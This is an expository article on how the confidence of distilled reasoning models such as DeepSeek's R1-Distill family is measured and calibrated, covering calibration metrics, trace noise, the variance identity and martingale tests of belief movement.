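# Distilled reasoning models and the calibration of their confidence

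## Confidence in language models and how reasoning models are trained

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time and gives a probability to every candidate for the next piece. People who use a model to answer medical questions, solve exam problems or make forecasts can use these probabilities to judge how far to trust its replies, but only if the probabilities match how often the replies are correct. For example, about 80% of the replies given with 80% confidence should be correct.

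The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024. Reasoning models write out long working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they give a final answer. Some smaller models learned to do this by imitating traces from a stronger model, a procedure called distillation. It is an open question whether this imitation makes their probabilities more decisive but less stable than those of other models.

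### Three readings of one model's confidence

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For any text so far, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step with the longer text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw might give "David" and the next "Fincher".

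These probabilities are for the next token, but a user wants to know how likely it is that Fincher directed the film. Researchers use three methods to derive that likelihood from the token probabilities, and Keeling and Street apply all three to the same question.

*Stated confidence* is the confidence level a model outputs when prompted for one. For example, a researcher prompts the model for its confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the model outputs "75%", and the researcher records 0.75. This method takes little compute and doesn't require access to the network's internals. But the figure is sampled text, so repeating the prompt may produce a different one.

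*Token-level confidence* comes from the model's output distribution. The researcher presents the claim that Fincher directed the film, asks for "True" or "False", and reads the probability of "True" without sampling an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the usual practice is to apply the softmax to the option letters alone, and *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) follows it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) applied the true-or-false format to the model's own output. They had the model propose an answer, then read the probability it gave to that answer being true. Confidence is harder to measure this way in free text. Fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, which reflects the length of the passage far more than its truth. Different wordings of the same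 answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", also split its probability between them.

The *share of repeated samples* avoids the problem of wording by counting answers. If 95 of 100 independent runs name Fincher, the reading is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, write the share for an answer $a$ to a question $x$ as

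$$\hat q_N(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $N$ is the number of runs that gave a readable answer and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when run $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The price is $N$ full generations per question, which for a reasoning model can mean many thousands of tokens each.

In a model that answers at once with a single letter, the last two readings measure nearly the same thing, since the share of samples settles towards the token probability as $N$ grows (provided the sampling software leaves the probabilities as they are). A reasoning trace separates them. The probability of the answer token is then $p(a \mid x, r)$, which depends on the particular trace $r$ that precedes it, while the share of samples estimates an average over all the traces the model might have written:

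$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

When a reasoning trace concludes that the answer is B, the model will then give B a probability close to 1. If the model answers the same question ten times, six traces might conclude B and four might conclude C. The token probability of the chosen answer would then be near 100% in every run, although only 60% of the runs chose B.

From here on, *belief* means a reading of one of these kinds and implies nothing about minds. Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to language models mean it literally. They find it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive, and think existing techniques might fail to track the states even if they do exist. We can check whether a number agrees with a frequency without settling these questions.

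### Calibration and its measures

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. Formally, for every level $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check every level, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare averages. The result is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, define as

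$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

with $n$ answers in $M$ bins. $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence. Zero is the best possible value.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

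$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and giving every answer 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

That second ability has a measure to itself, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

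$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{right}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could make the ECE much worse.

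Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives 60% confidence to five answers, three of them right, and 80% to the other five, four of them right. Model B gives 60% to each of its seven right answers and 40% to each of its three wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since each group is right exactly as often as its confidence implies. Yet its confidence is a weak guide to which answers to discard. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 3. Counting each tie as half gives $(8 + 5)/21$, or 0.62. Model B's confidence is far too low, which gives it a very poor ECE, but discarding every answer below 50% would remove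 all its errors. Model B also has the better Brier score.

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. The zero for Model A assumes that its 60% answers share one bin and its 80% answers another. With one answer in each of ten bins, the same data give an ECE of 0.40, because the accuracy of a single answer is either 0% or 100%, never 60% or 80%. This problem is much smaller in large tests, but some popular tests are small. AIME, a mathematics competition on which developers often report scores, has 30 questions a year in the sets that Zeng and colleagues used. They report ECE with ten equal-width bins and also with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Kadavath and colleagues used bins with equal numbers throughout, so ECE values from the two studies are not directly comparable.

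### From base model to reasoning model

Every training route starts from a *base model*, which developers train to predict the next token in a large body of text. Most of the later evidence concerns models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training loss falls as the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the text, so there is some reason to expect a base model to be calibrated, at least for tokens, even if nobody has trained it specifically for calibration.

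A base model continues text and does not reliably follow requests. To make an *instruct model*, developers first train the base model on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies, a second network is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce replies that this network scores highly. This preference tuning favours replies that people like, which may not have accurate probabilities.

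An *RL reasoning model* owes its reasoning to reinforcement learning with a different reward, usually a check of the final answer. DeepSeek-AI, the company's research team, describes the plainest case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from the base model, the team sampled 16 outputs for each question. A rule-based checker rewarded correct answers, with a further reward for putting the trace and the answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

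$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right, each right one has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the format reward. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. No part of the reward depends on confidence, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation that reaches the right answer.

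R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore trained the released DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand edited traces, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on a much larger collection, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that included preference rewards. DeepSeek-R1 counts as an RL reasoning model, but its training also included a good deal of imitation.

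A *distilled reasoning model* learns by imitation alone. Its developers collect questions with the traces and answers that a stronger model, the teacher, wrote for them, and fine-tune a smaller model, the student, to reproduce that text. For a question $x$ and a teacher's output $y$, the training lowers

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the output before token $t$. This is ordinary next-token prediction on an unusual body of text. The student receives the words that the teacher happened to produce. It does not receive the probabilities behind them, so a step that the teacher would have written nine times in ten looks the same as one it would have written one time in ten.

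A model can also be distilled first and then trained with reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-14B-Preview and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, two of the RL reasoning models that Zeng and colleagues tested, began as distilled models from DeepSeek and then went through reinforcement learning on code and on mathematics. Each can be compared with the distilled model it came from, which is valuable because most other pairs of models differ in several respects at once. Hariri and colleagues warn that two reasoning models may differ in training signal, reasoning style and computing budget at the same time.

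### The R1-Distill recipe

The most studied distilled models are the six in DeepSeek's R1-Distill family. Their training set had 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly mathematics (395,285) and code (211,129), with about 10,000 each from science and logic. The remaining 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came mostly from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data or from prompting that model. Mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and general ones about 1,400.

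The team created the reasoning examples by sampling several outputs for each question and keeping only the correct ones. They checked correctness with a fixed rule where possible, and otherwise used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the output with a reference answer. They also removed outputs with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They then trained each student model on the full set of examples two or three times. They did not follow this with reinforcement learning, although *DeepSeek-R1* states that it could have raised performance substantially.

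The identity of the teacher is less clear than the family name suggests. According to the paper's section on data, the traces came from an intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1, taken after the first round of reinforcement learning. Elsewhere, the paper describes the samples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, as does the model card that DeepSeek published with the weights. If the more detailed account is right, the released R1 is not quite the model that taught the students, which matters when comparing them.

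The starting points also varied:

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Type of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mathematics model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct model |

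Only the largest student started from an instruct model. In the results of Zeng and colleagues, "Qwen2.5-14B" means the instruct version, but the 14B student started from the base model. Because the instruct model and the student were trained separately from the same base model, a difference in their confidence may come from the instruct model's preference tuning as much as from the student's traces.

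The recipe worked very well for accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek-AI trained from the same Qwen2.5-32B using reinforcement learning without distillation. Others have copied the method. Hugging Face trained *OpenR1 Distill 7B* on 350,000 verified DeepSeek-R1 traces, starting from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that accepts longer texts.

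### Calibration before reasoning models: a short history

Research on calibration in language models predates reasoning models, and its best-known results describe systems that answered without a long reasoning trace. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) examined models such as T5 on question answering and found that the probabilities they gave their answers were far from their actual accuracy, even when they scored well.

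Two years later Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, reported much better calibration in base models of up to 52 billion parameters. When a question listed lettered options and the model had only to supply a letter, the probabilities the largest models assigned to the options closely matched their accuracy across a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But it was sensitive to format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

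The same researchers looked briefly at models after RLHF and found them miscalibrated. They corrected much of the miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides every score $z_t$ by a constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. The success of this simple correction suggests that preference tuning had mostly exaggerated the gaps between options and had done less harm to their ranking. Preference tuning can also leave accuracy unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so equal accuracy does not guarantee that two versions of a model have equally good probabilities.

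These findings concern token-level confidence in models that are now several generations old. A more recent study, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), measured confidence by sampling repeated answers to open-ended questions and grouping them by meaning. Base models were again well calibrated, but instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. So did chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The proposed explanation is that a base model's samples are calibrated when the model can easily predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. That prediction is presumably much harder when the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

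## Sharpness, noise and volatility told apart

Calling a distilled reasoning model "sharper but noisier" than an instruct model could mean several things. Its probabilities might be closer to 0 and 1, vary more when someone repeats a question, shift more while the model writes a reasoning trace, or change more in response to news. A model can have some of these properties without the others, so each needs its own experiment.

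| Claim | Term | Readings to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities are more extreme | sharpness | one per question, over many questions |
| Repeated runs disagree more | trace noise | several traces on one unchanged question |
| The probability shifts more during reasoning | belief movement within a trace | several points in one trace |
| The probability jumps further after news | belief movement after evidence | before and after the new evidence |

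### Sharpness

*Sharpness* is how far a model's probabilities lie from 50%, or from the rate at which such events usually happen. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats it as a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, a simple measure is the average of $(p - 0.5)^2$, which is 0 for a model that always answers 50% and 0.25 for one that only answers 0% or 100%.

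Two calibrated forecasters can differ in sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a centre that changes at random. One forecaster knows the centre every time and issues exactly that curve. Another knows only the long-run record and issues the same wider curve, with a variance of 2, every time. Both pass the usual calibration check, but the first forecaster's forecasts are much more useful. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts.

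A model that gives 99% to every claim is extremely sharp, but if half the claims are false, it is also badly overconfident. More extreme probabilities after distillation would be an improvement only if they matched how often the claims were true.

### Trace noise and what it costs

*Trace noise* is variation in a model's probability across different sampled traces for the same question, when that variation is uninformative about the truth. Anyone who uses a reasoning model through a commercial service will encounter it. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that a model with the same settings can follow different reasoning paths and reach different answers from one run to the next, and that most providers offer no way to fix the random draws.

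Language models showed some variation of this kind before reasoning models existed. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of weather and political events, five times each with identical prompts. The models had to reply with only a number, which varied most when the average reply was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. A fair comparison of noise between two models therefore needs questions on which their average probabilities are similar.

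The Brier score shows exactly how much such noise costs. Take one event, and let $y$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Let $p$ be the probability from a single trace and $\bar p$ the average over all the traces the model might write. The error $p - y$ is the sum of $p - \bar p$ and $\bar p - y$, so its expected square is

$$E[(p-y)^2] = E[(\bar p-y)^2] + \text{Var}(p) + 2E[(p-\bar p)(\bar p-y)]$$

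If the variation between traces is independent of the outcome, $p - \bar p$ averages zero whether or not the event happens, and the last term vanishes. This leaves the *variance identity*:

$$E[(p-y)^2] = E[(\bar p-y)^2] + \text{Var}(p)$$

The expected Brier score of one trace equals the Brier score of the average forecast plus the variance between traces, provided the random draws that produce a trace are independent of the outcome. This condition is easy to meet for outside events, such as next month's election.

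Suppose 70% of a model's traces give an event a probability of 0.95 and the other 30% give it 0.05. The average is 0.68, and the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.9^2$, or 0.170. Suppose also that events of this kind happen 68% of the time, so that the average is exactly right. Its expected Brier score is $0.68 \times 0.32$, or 0.218. A single trace has an expected score of 0.388, much worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50%. Averaging $k$ independent traces divides the variance by $k$:

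| Traces averaged | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.388 |
| 5 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 0.235 |
| no limit | 0.218 |

This model needs six traces per question to beat a constant 50%, even though its average contains all the information a forecaster could want.

The example also shows how noise can masquerade as sharpness. Every single reading lies 0.45 from the middle of the scale, but the average lies only 0.18 from it. The same algebra gives

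$$E[(p-0.5)^2] = (\bar p-0.5)^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

or $0.2025 = 0.0324 + 0.1701$. About 84% of the sharpness in the single readings is trace noise. When a question is hard enough that different traces reach opposite conclusions, and each trace ends in near certainty, the readings will be both extreme and unstable. "Sharper" and "noisier" then describe the same fact. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is sharper for any other reason has to average several traces per question before measuring the distance from 50%.

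Models with similar overall scores can differ in noise. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast news events. They trained five versions that differed only in the scoring rule used for the reward, then took five forecasts from each version on each of 965 new questions. The version rewarded with the Brier score had a Brier score of 0.1648, and the version rewarded with a logarithmic score had one of 0.1653. The team used a statistical model to divide the forecast error into bias, information and noise. The Brier-trained version had gained the most information of the five, with little change in noise, while the log-trained version had the least noise. This difference between the two held when the team repeated both training runs with three random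 seeds.

Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may still suit someone who can average repeated forecasts, while someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer a less noisy one. Their category of noise is broader than trace noise. If an irrelevant detail in a question raised the forecast in every run, their method would count the increase as noise, even if every run produced the same forecast.

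### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score also splits in another way, which shows what kind of damage the noise does. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, sort forecasts into bins, with one bin for each probability the forecaster uses. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between a bin's probability and the frequency of the event in that bin. The *refinement score* is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins. It is low when each bin contains events that mostly turned out the same way. The two parts add up to the whole:

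$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}$$

Foster and Hart illustrate this with a place where it rains every other day. The table gives the scores over an even number of days.

| Forecasts on rainy and dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

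The constant 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster who gives 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly. Changing each 75% to 100% and each 25% to 0% would correct the forecasts without any new knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, because a forecaster can guarantee good long-run calibration without knowing anything about the weather.

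Trace noise can worsen either calibration or refinement. In the example with readings of 0.95 and 0.05, every event has the same 68% chance, so there are no likelier events to separate from less likely ones. The refinement score stays at 0.218, and the entire 0.170 variance of the readings becomes calibration error, because events in both the 95% bin and the 5% bin happen 68% of the time.

Now suppose that half the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance. The model always answers either 100% or 0%. It answers 100% in nine traces out of ten for the likely events and in one trace out of ten for the unlikely ones. Its average over traces matches the true chance for both kinds and has a Brier score of 0.09. The variance between traces is also 0.09, so a single trace scores 0.18. This time the noise puts some unlikely events in the top bin and some likely ones in the bottom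 bin. The calibration score rises from 0 to 0.032, and the refinement score from 0.09 to 0.148.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the probabilities, so it can reduce the calibration error but cannot move events that were placed in the wrong bin to the right one. Averaging several traces corrects both problems but requires more compute.

### When the probability concerns the model's own answer

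The variance identity assumes that every trace gives a probability for the same event. Most tests of reasoning models instead measure confidence in the model's own answer, and different traces may give different answers. Correctness then varies from trace to trace, and confidence may justifiably vary with it.

The earlier figures can also illustrate this. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times. In 70% of the runs it finds the right answer and states 95% confidence. In the other 30% it makes a mistake, cannot verify the result, and states 5% confidence. The average is again 0.68 and the variance again 0.170, but the Brier score of the individual readings is 0.0025, which is almost perfect. If a researcher replaced every reading with the average, the score would worsen to 0.210, because all the variation in the readings was information about which runs had failed.

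For a general rule, let $c$ be 1 when a run's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, with an average of $\bar c$ over runs. Then

$$E[(p-c)^2] = \text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(c) - 2\,\text{Cov}(p,c) + (\bar p-\bar c)^2$$

Replacing each confidence with the average removes the first and third terms. This helps only when $\text{Var}(p)$ is larger than $2\,\text{Cov}(p,c)$, that is, when confidence is only weakly related to correctness across runs. A study that reports the spread of a model's confidence over repeated runs as instability leaves out the covariance, which could reverse its conclusion.

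It helps to separate two probabilities that a model might state. *Question confidence* is the chance that the model will solve a problem, before it has written anything. *Answer confidence* is the chance that a particular answer is right, given the trace that led to it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, who train models to state both, define them as

$$P(c=1 \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(c=1 \mid x, r, a)$$

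where $x$ is the problem, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer. In the mathematics example, question confidence should be 70% every time, and any variation in it would be noise. Answer confidence should be high in some runs and low in others. If the model gets both right, the average of its answer confidence over many runs will equal its question confidence, since both averages count the same successes.

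Conversely, confidence in the chosen answer can be stable even when there is noise. In the earlier example of ten traces, six ending in B and four in C, suppose the chosen letter always has a token probability of 0.99. That confidence has zero variance, but the probability of B is 0.99 in six runs and at most 0.01 in the other four, a variance of about 0.23. Whether B is correct does not depend on the run, so the variance identity applies to the probability of B, and its full variance is added to the average squared error of single readings. For reasoning models, recording the probability of every option is therefore much more informative than recording only that of the chosen one.

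### Belief movement and the martingale condition

*Belief movement* is the change in a probability as a trace grows or as new evidence comes in. Some movement is desirable, since a forecaster whose probabilities never changed would be ignoring that evidence. A test therefore needs a standard for how much movement is reasonable, preferably one that doesn't require knowing the right probabilities.

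Such a standard exists for a *Bayesian*, an ideal reasoner who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory. If $p_t$ is her probability for an event at time $t$, then

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at time } t] = p_t$$

This is the *martingale condition*. She can expect a large change tomorrow, but the possible rises and falls must average out to zero. If she is at 60% and expects to be at 70% tomorrow on average, she already has grounds to be at 70% today.

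Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the condition into a test. They measure movement by the squared change in probability, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0 at certainty. For a single step, a little algebra gives

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 - \bigl[p_t(1-p_t) - p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\bigr] = (2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$$

The factor $2p_t - 1$ is known at time $t$, and the martingale condition makes the expected value of $p_t - p_{t+1}$ zero, so the right-hand side has an expected value of zero. A Bayesian's expected squared movement therefore equals her expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

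In one of their examples, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability of two heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 0% or 100%. Either way, her total movement is $1/16 + 1/4$, or 5/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, with a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, $0.25 \times 0.75$.

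Now take a model whose probability for some event goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.9:

| Step | Squared movement | Fall in $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The model's probability has moved three times as much as its uncertainty has fallen. A perfect Bayesian could follow the same path, even though it looks erratic. Suppose her evidence moves her from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances. From 0.8, she has a one-third chance of falling to 0.4 and otherwise rises to 1. From 0.4, she has a four-ninths chance of rising to 0.9 and otherwise falls to 0. Every step satisfies the martingale condition, and she will follow the path in the table about 7% of the time. Averaged over all possible paths, her movement equals the fall in her uncertainty.

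The equality concerns averages, so a single path can count against a reasoner only if its movement is extreme. For a Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the outcome, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement exceeds about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The path above would end with a total of 0.51 if the event happened and 1.31 if it did not. No single path, however smooth, is evidence of too little movement. For example, if a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, each day without one raises his chances a little, and an observer's probability may climb to 100% in tiny steps.

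The practical test pools many steps from many questions and checks whether the average difference between movement and fall in uncertainty is further from zero than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it when the total movement in the data is below 3. They also report the ratio of movement to fall in uncertainty, which should be about 1. The ratio was 1.2 for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, so their probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, it was close to 1 after rapid changes that looked like trading noise were removed. The forecasters' ratio is a useful benchmark for the volatility of a language model.

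A ratio above 1 indicates a tendency to drift back towards 50%, which can come from overreacting to new evidence or underweighting earlier information. Confirmation bias and underreaction produce a ratio below 1. The test cannot detect errors in steps that start from exactly 50%, because $2p_t - 1$ is then zero. A model can also pass the test while being wrong. For example, one that gives 90% to everything and never changes has no excess movement. Adding the actual outcome as a last step catches many such cases.

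### Noise that looks like movement

When this test is applied to a language model, trace noise contaminates the probability readings it relies on. Suppose a researcher asks the model with readings of 0.95 and 0.05 about the same event every day for a week, using one trace a day, and there is no news. The expected squared difference between two independent readings is twice their variance, here 0.34 a day. Average uncertainty does not fall, so the model appears to overreact greatly even though there was no news.

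Augenblick and Rabin derived this inflation of $2\sigma^2$ per step, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reading error. They considered it minor for human data. In one of their simulations, 95% of readings of a true 50% fell within a band 20 points wide, and the ratio rose only from 1 to 1.084. A model that gives 95% on one run and 5% on the next is much noisier than that.

The same bias affects a related test, the Martingale Score of He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, which is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a probability from its starting value. The slope should be zero. With noise it comes out negative, because a reading that is too high by accident will probably be followed by a lower one. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that a perfectly rational agent with noisy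 readings would have an expected slope of

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(\beta)+\sigma^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the agent's true probability. Both tests would therefore wrongly find overreaction.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the reading from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. They correct excess movement by estimating the noise from how consecutive changes tend to reverse each other, then subtracting it. They tested both corrections on 300 simulated runs of a Bayesian agent, with about as much noise as they had found in readings from language models. Before correction, the agent had an excess movement of 0.024 per step and a slope of −0.035. After correction, neither figure differed reliably from zero. The five language models they studied, which chose biochemical experiments based on earlier results, still overreacted to new data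 after the correction.

These corrections require the errors in successive readings to be independent. That is plausible when a researcher runs a new trace before and after each piece of news, but much less plausible when several readings come from the same trace, because an early mistake in the reasoning will affect everything after it.

Augenblick and Rabin observe that random fluctuation in someone's genuine beliefs is itself a departure from rationality, and that a test should detect it. For a language model, whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to news should remove it, ideally by averaging many traces at each point. A user who sees only one trace before the news and one after gets the noise and the response together.

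### Swings and the strength of evidence

A large swing after news is a fault only if the news was weak. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an event by a factor for the strength of the evidence. If a report is four times as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it is not, the factor is 4. A forecaster at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. A forecaster already at 80% should move to 16 to 1, or about 94%. The same report therefore justifies a swing of 30 points in the first case and about 14 in the second. A model with sharper probabilities should often have smaller swings in percentage points, so a comparison that ignores the starting points would make it seem to respond too little to evidence. Comparing changes in the logarithm of the odds avoids this problem, because the same evidence should produce the same change from any starting point.

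Averaging over evidence of different strengths can also mislead. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If a language model did the same, its average swing in confidence could be about the right size even though nearly every individual swing was too large or too small. A good experiment would therefore use evidence of several known strengths.

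### Thinking without new evidence

The martingale condition describes how new information should change a probability. A model that writes a trace without searching the web or running a tool gets no new information from outside, so it is debatable whether the condition applies to it.

A textbook Bayesian has already worked out every logical consequence of what she knows. If someone asks her whether 7,919 is prime, she immediately assigns a probability of 0 or 1. Because thinking never changes her mind, we can't use her example to judge how much thinking should change anyone else's.

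Real reasoners have to calculate, however, and the result of a calculation can serve as evidence. About 28% of the numbers near 8,000 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, so 28% is a sensible starting probability that 7,919 is prime. A reasoner might then divide by 3. The probability falls to 0 for the third of such numbers that are divisible by 3 and rises to 42% for the rest. Two thirds of 42% is 28%, so the average probability after the division equals the probability before it, as the condition requires.

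A more general argument does not depend on a theory of rationality. Suppose that a model considers many fixed claims, and that its average probability for them is 60% before it reasons and 80% afterwards. The proportion of the claims that are true has not changed, so the model must have been miscalibrated at the start, at the end, or both. Similarly, if the average probability for any group of claims that someone could pick out from the text so far predictably rises or falls during reasoning, the readings are miscalibrated at some point. On this view, even a reasoner who only thinks must meet the condition to be well calibrated at every stage.

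The argument works only if the claim stays the same. Researchers may instead track the model's confidence in whichever answer is currently ahead, which should normally rise. Suppose A and B start at 50% each, and reasoning leads to 90% for A half the time and 90% for B the other half. The probability of A still averages 50% after reasoning, but the probability of the leading answer rises from 50% to 90% every time, without any error by the reasoner.

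Another kind of reading satisfies the condition automatically. A researcher can stop a trace halfway, let the model finish it 100 times, and count how often it ends in A. The chance that a run will end in A is a martingale, even if the model reasons terribly, because the chance at the halfway point is the average of the chances at the next step. An *early-stopping probe*, which cuts the trace short and forces the model to answer at once, can violate the condition.

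*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the condition to a model that receives no outside evidence. The only information that accumulates is the model's own earlier answers, and the condition requires that its distribution over answers not shift systematically as it generates more. If this holds, the distribution settles towards a limit, which the paper treats as the model's final belief. He and colleagues also treat reasoning as updating, with the start of the model's output as the earlier belief and the end as the later one.

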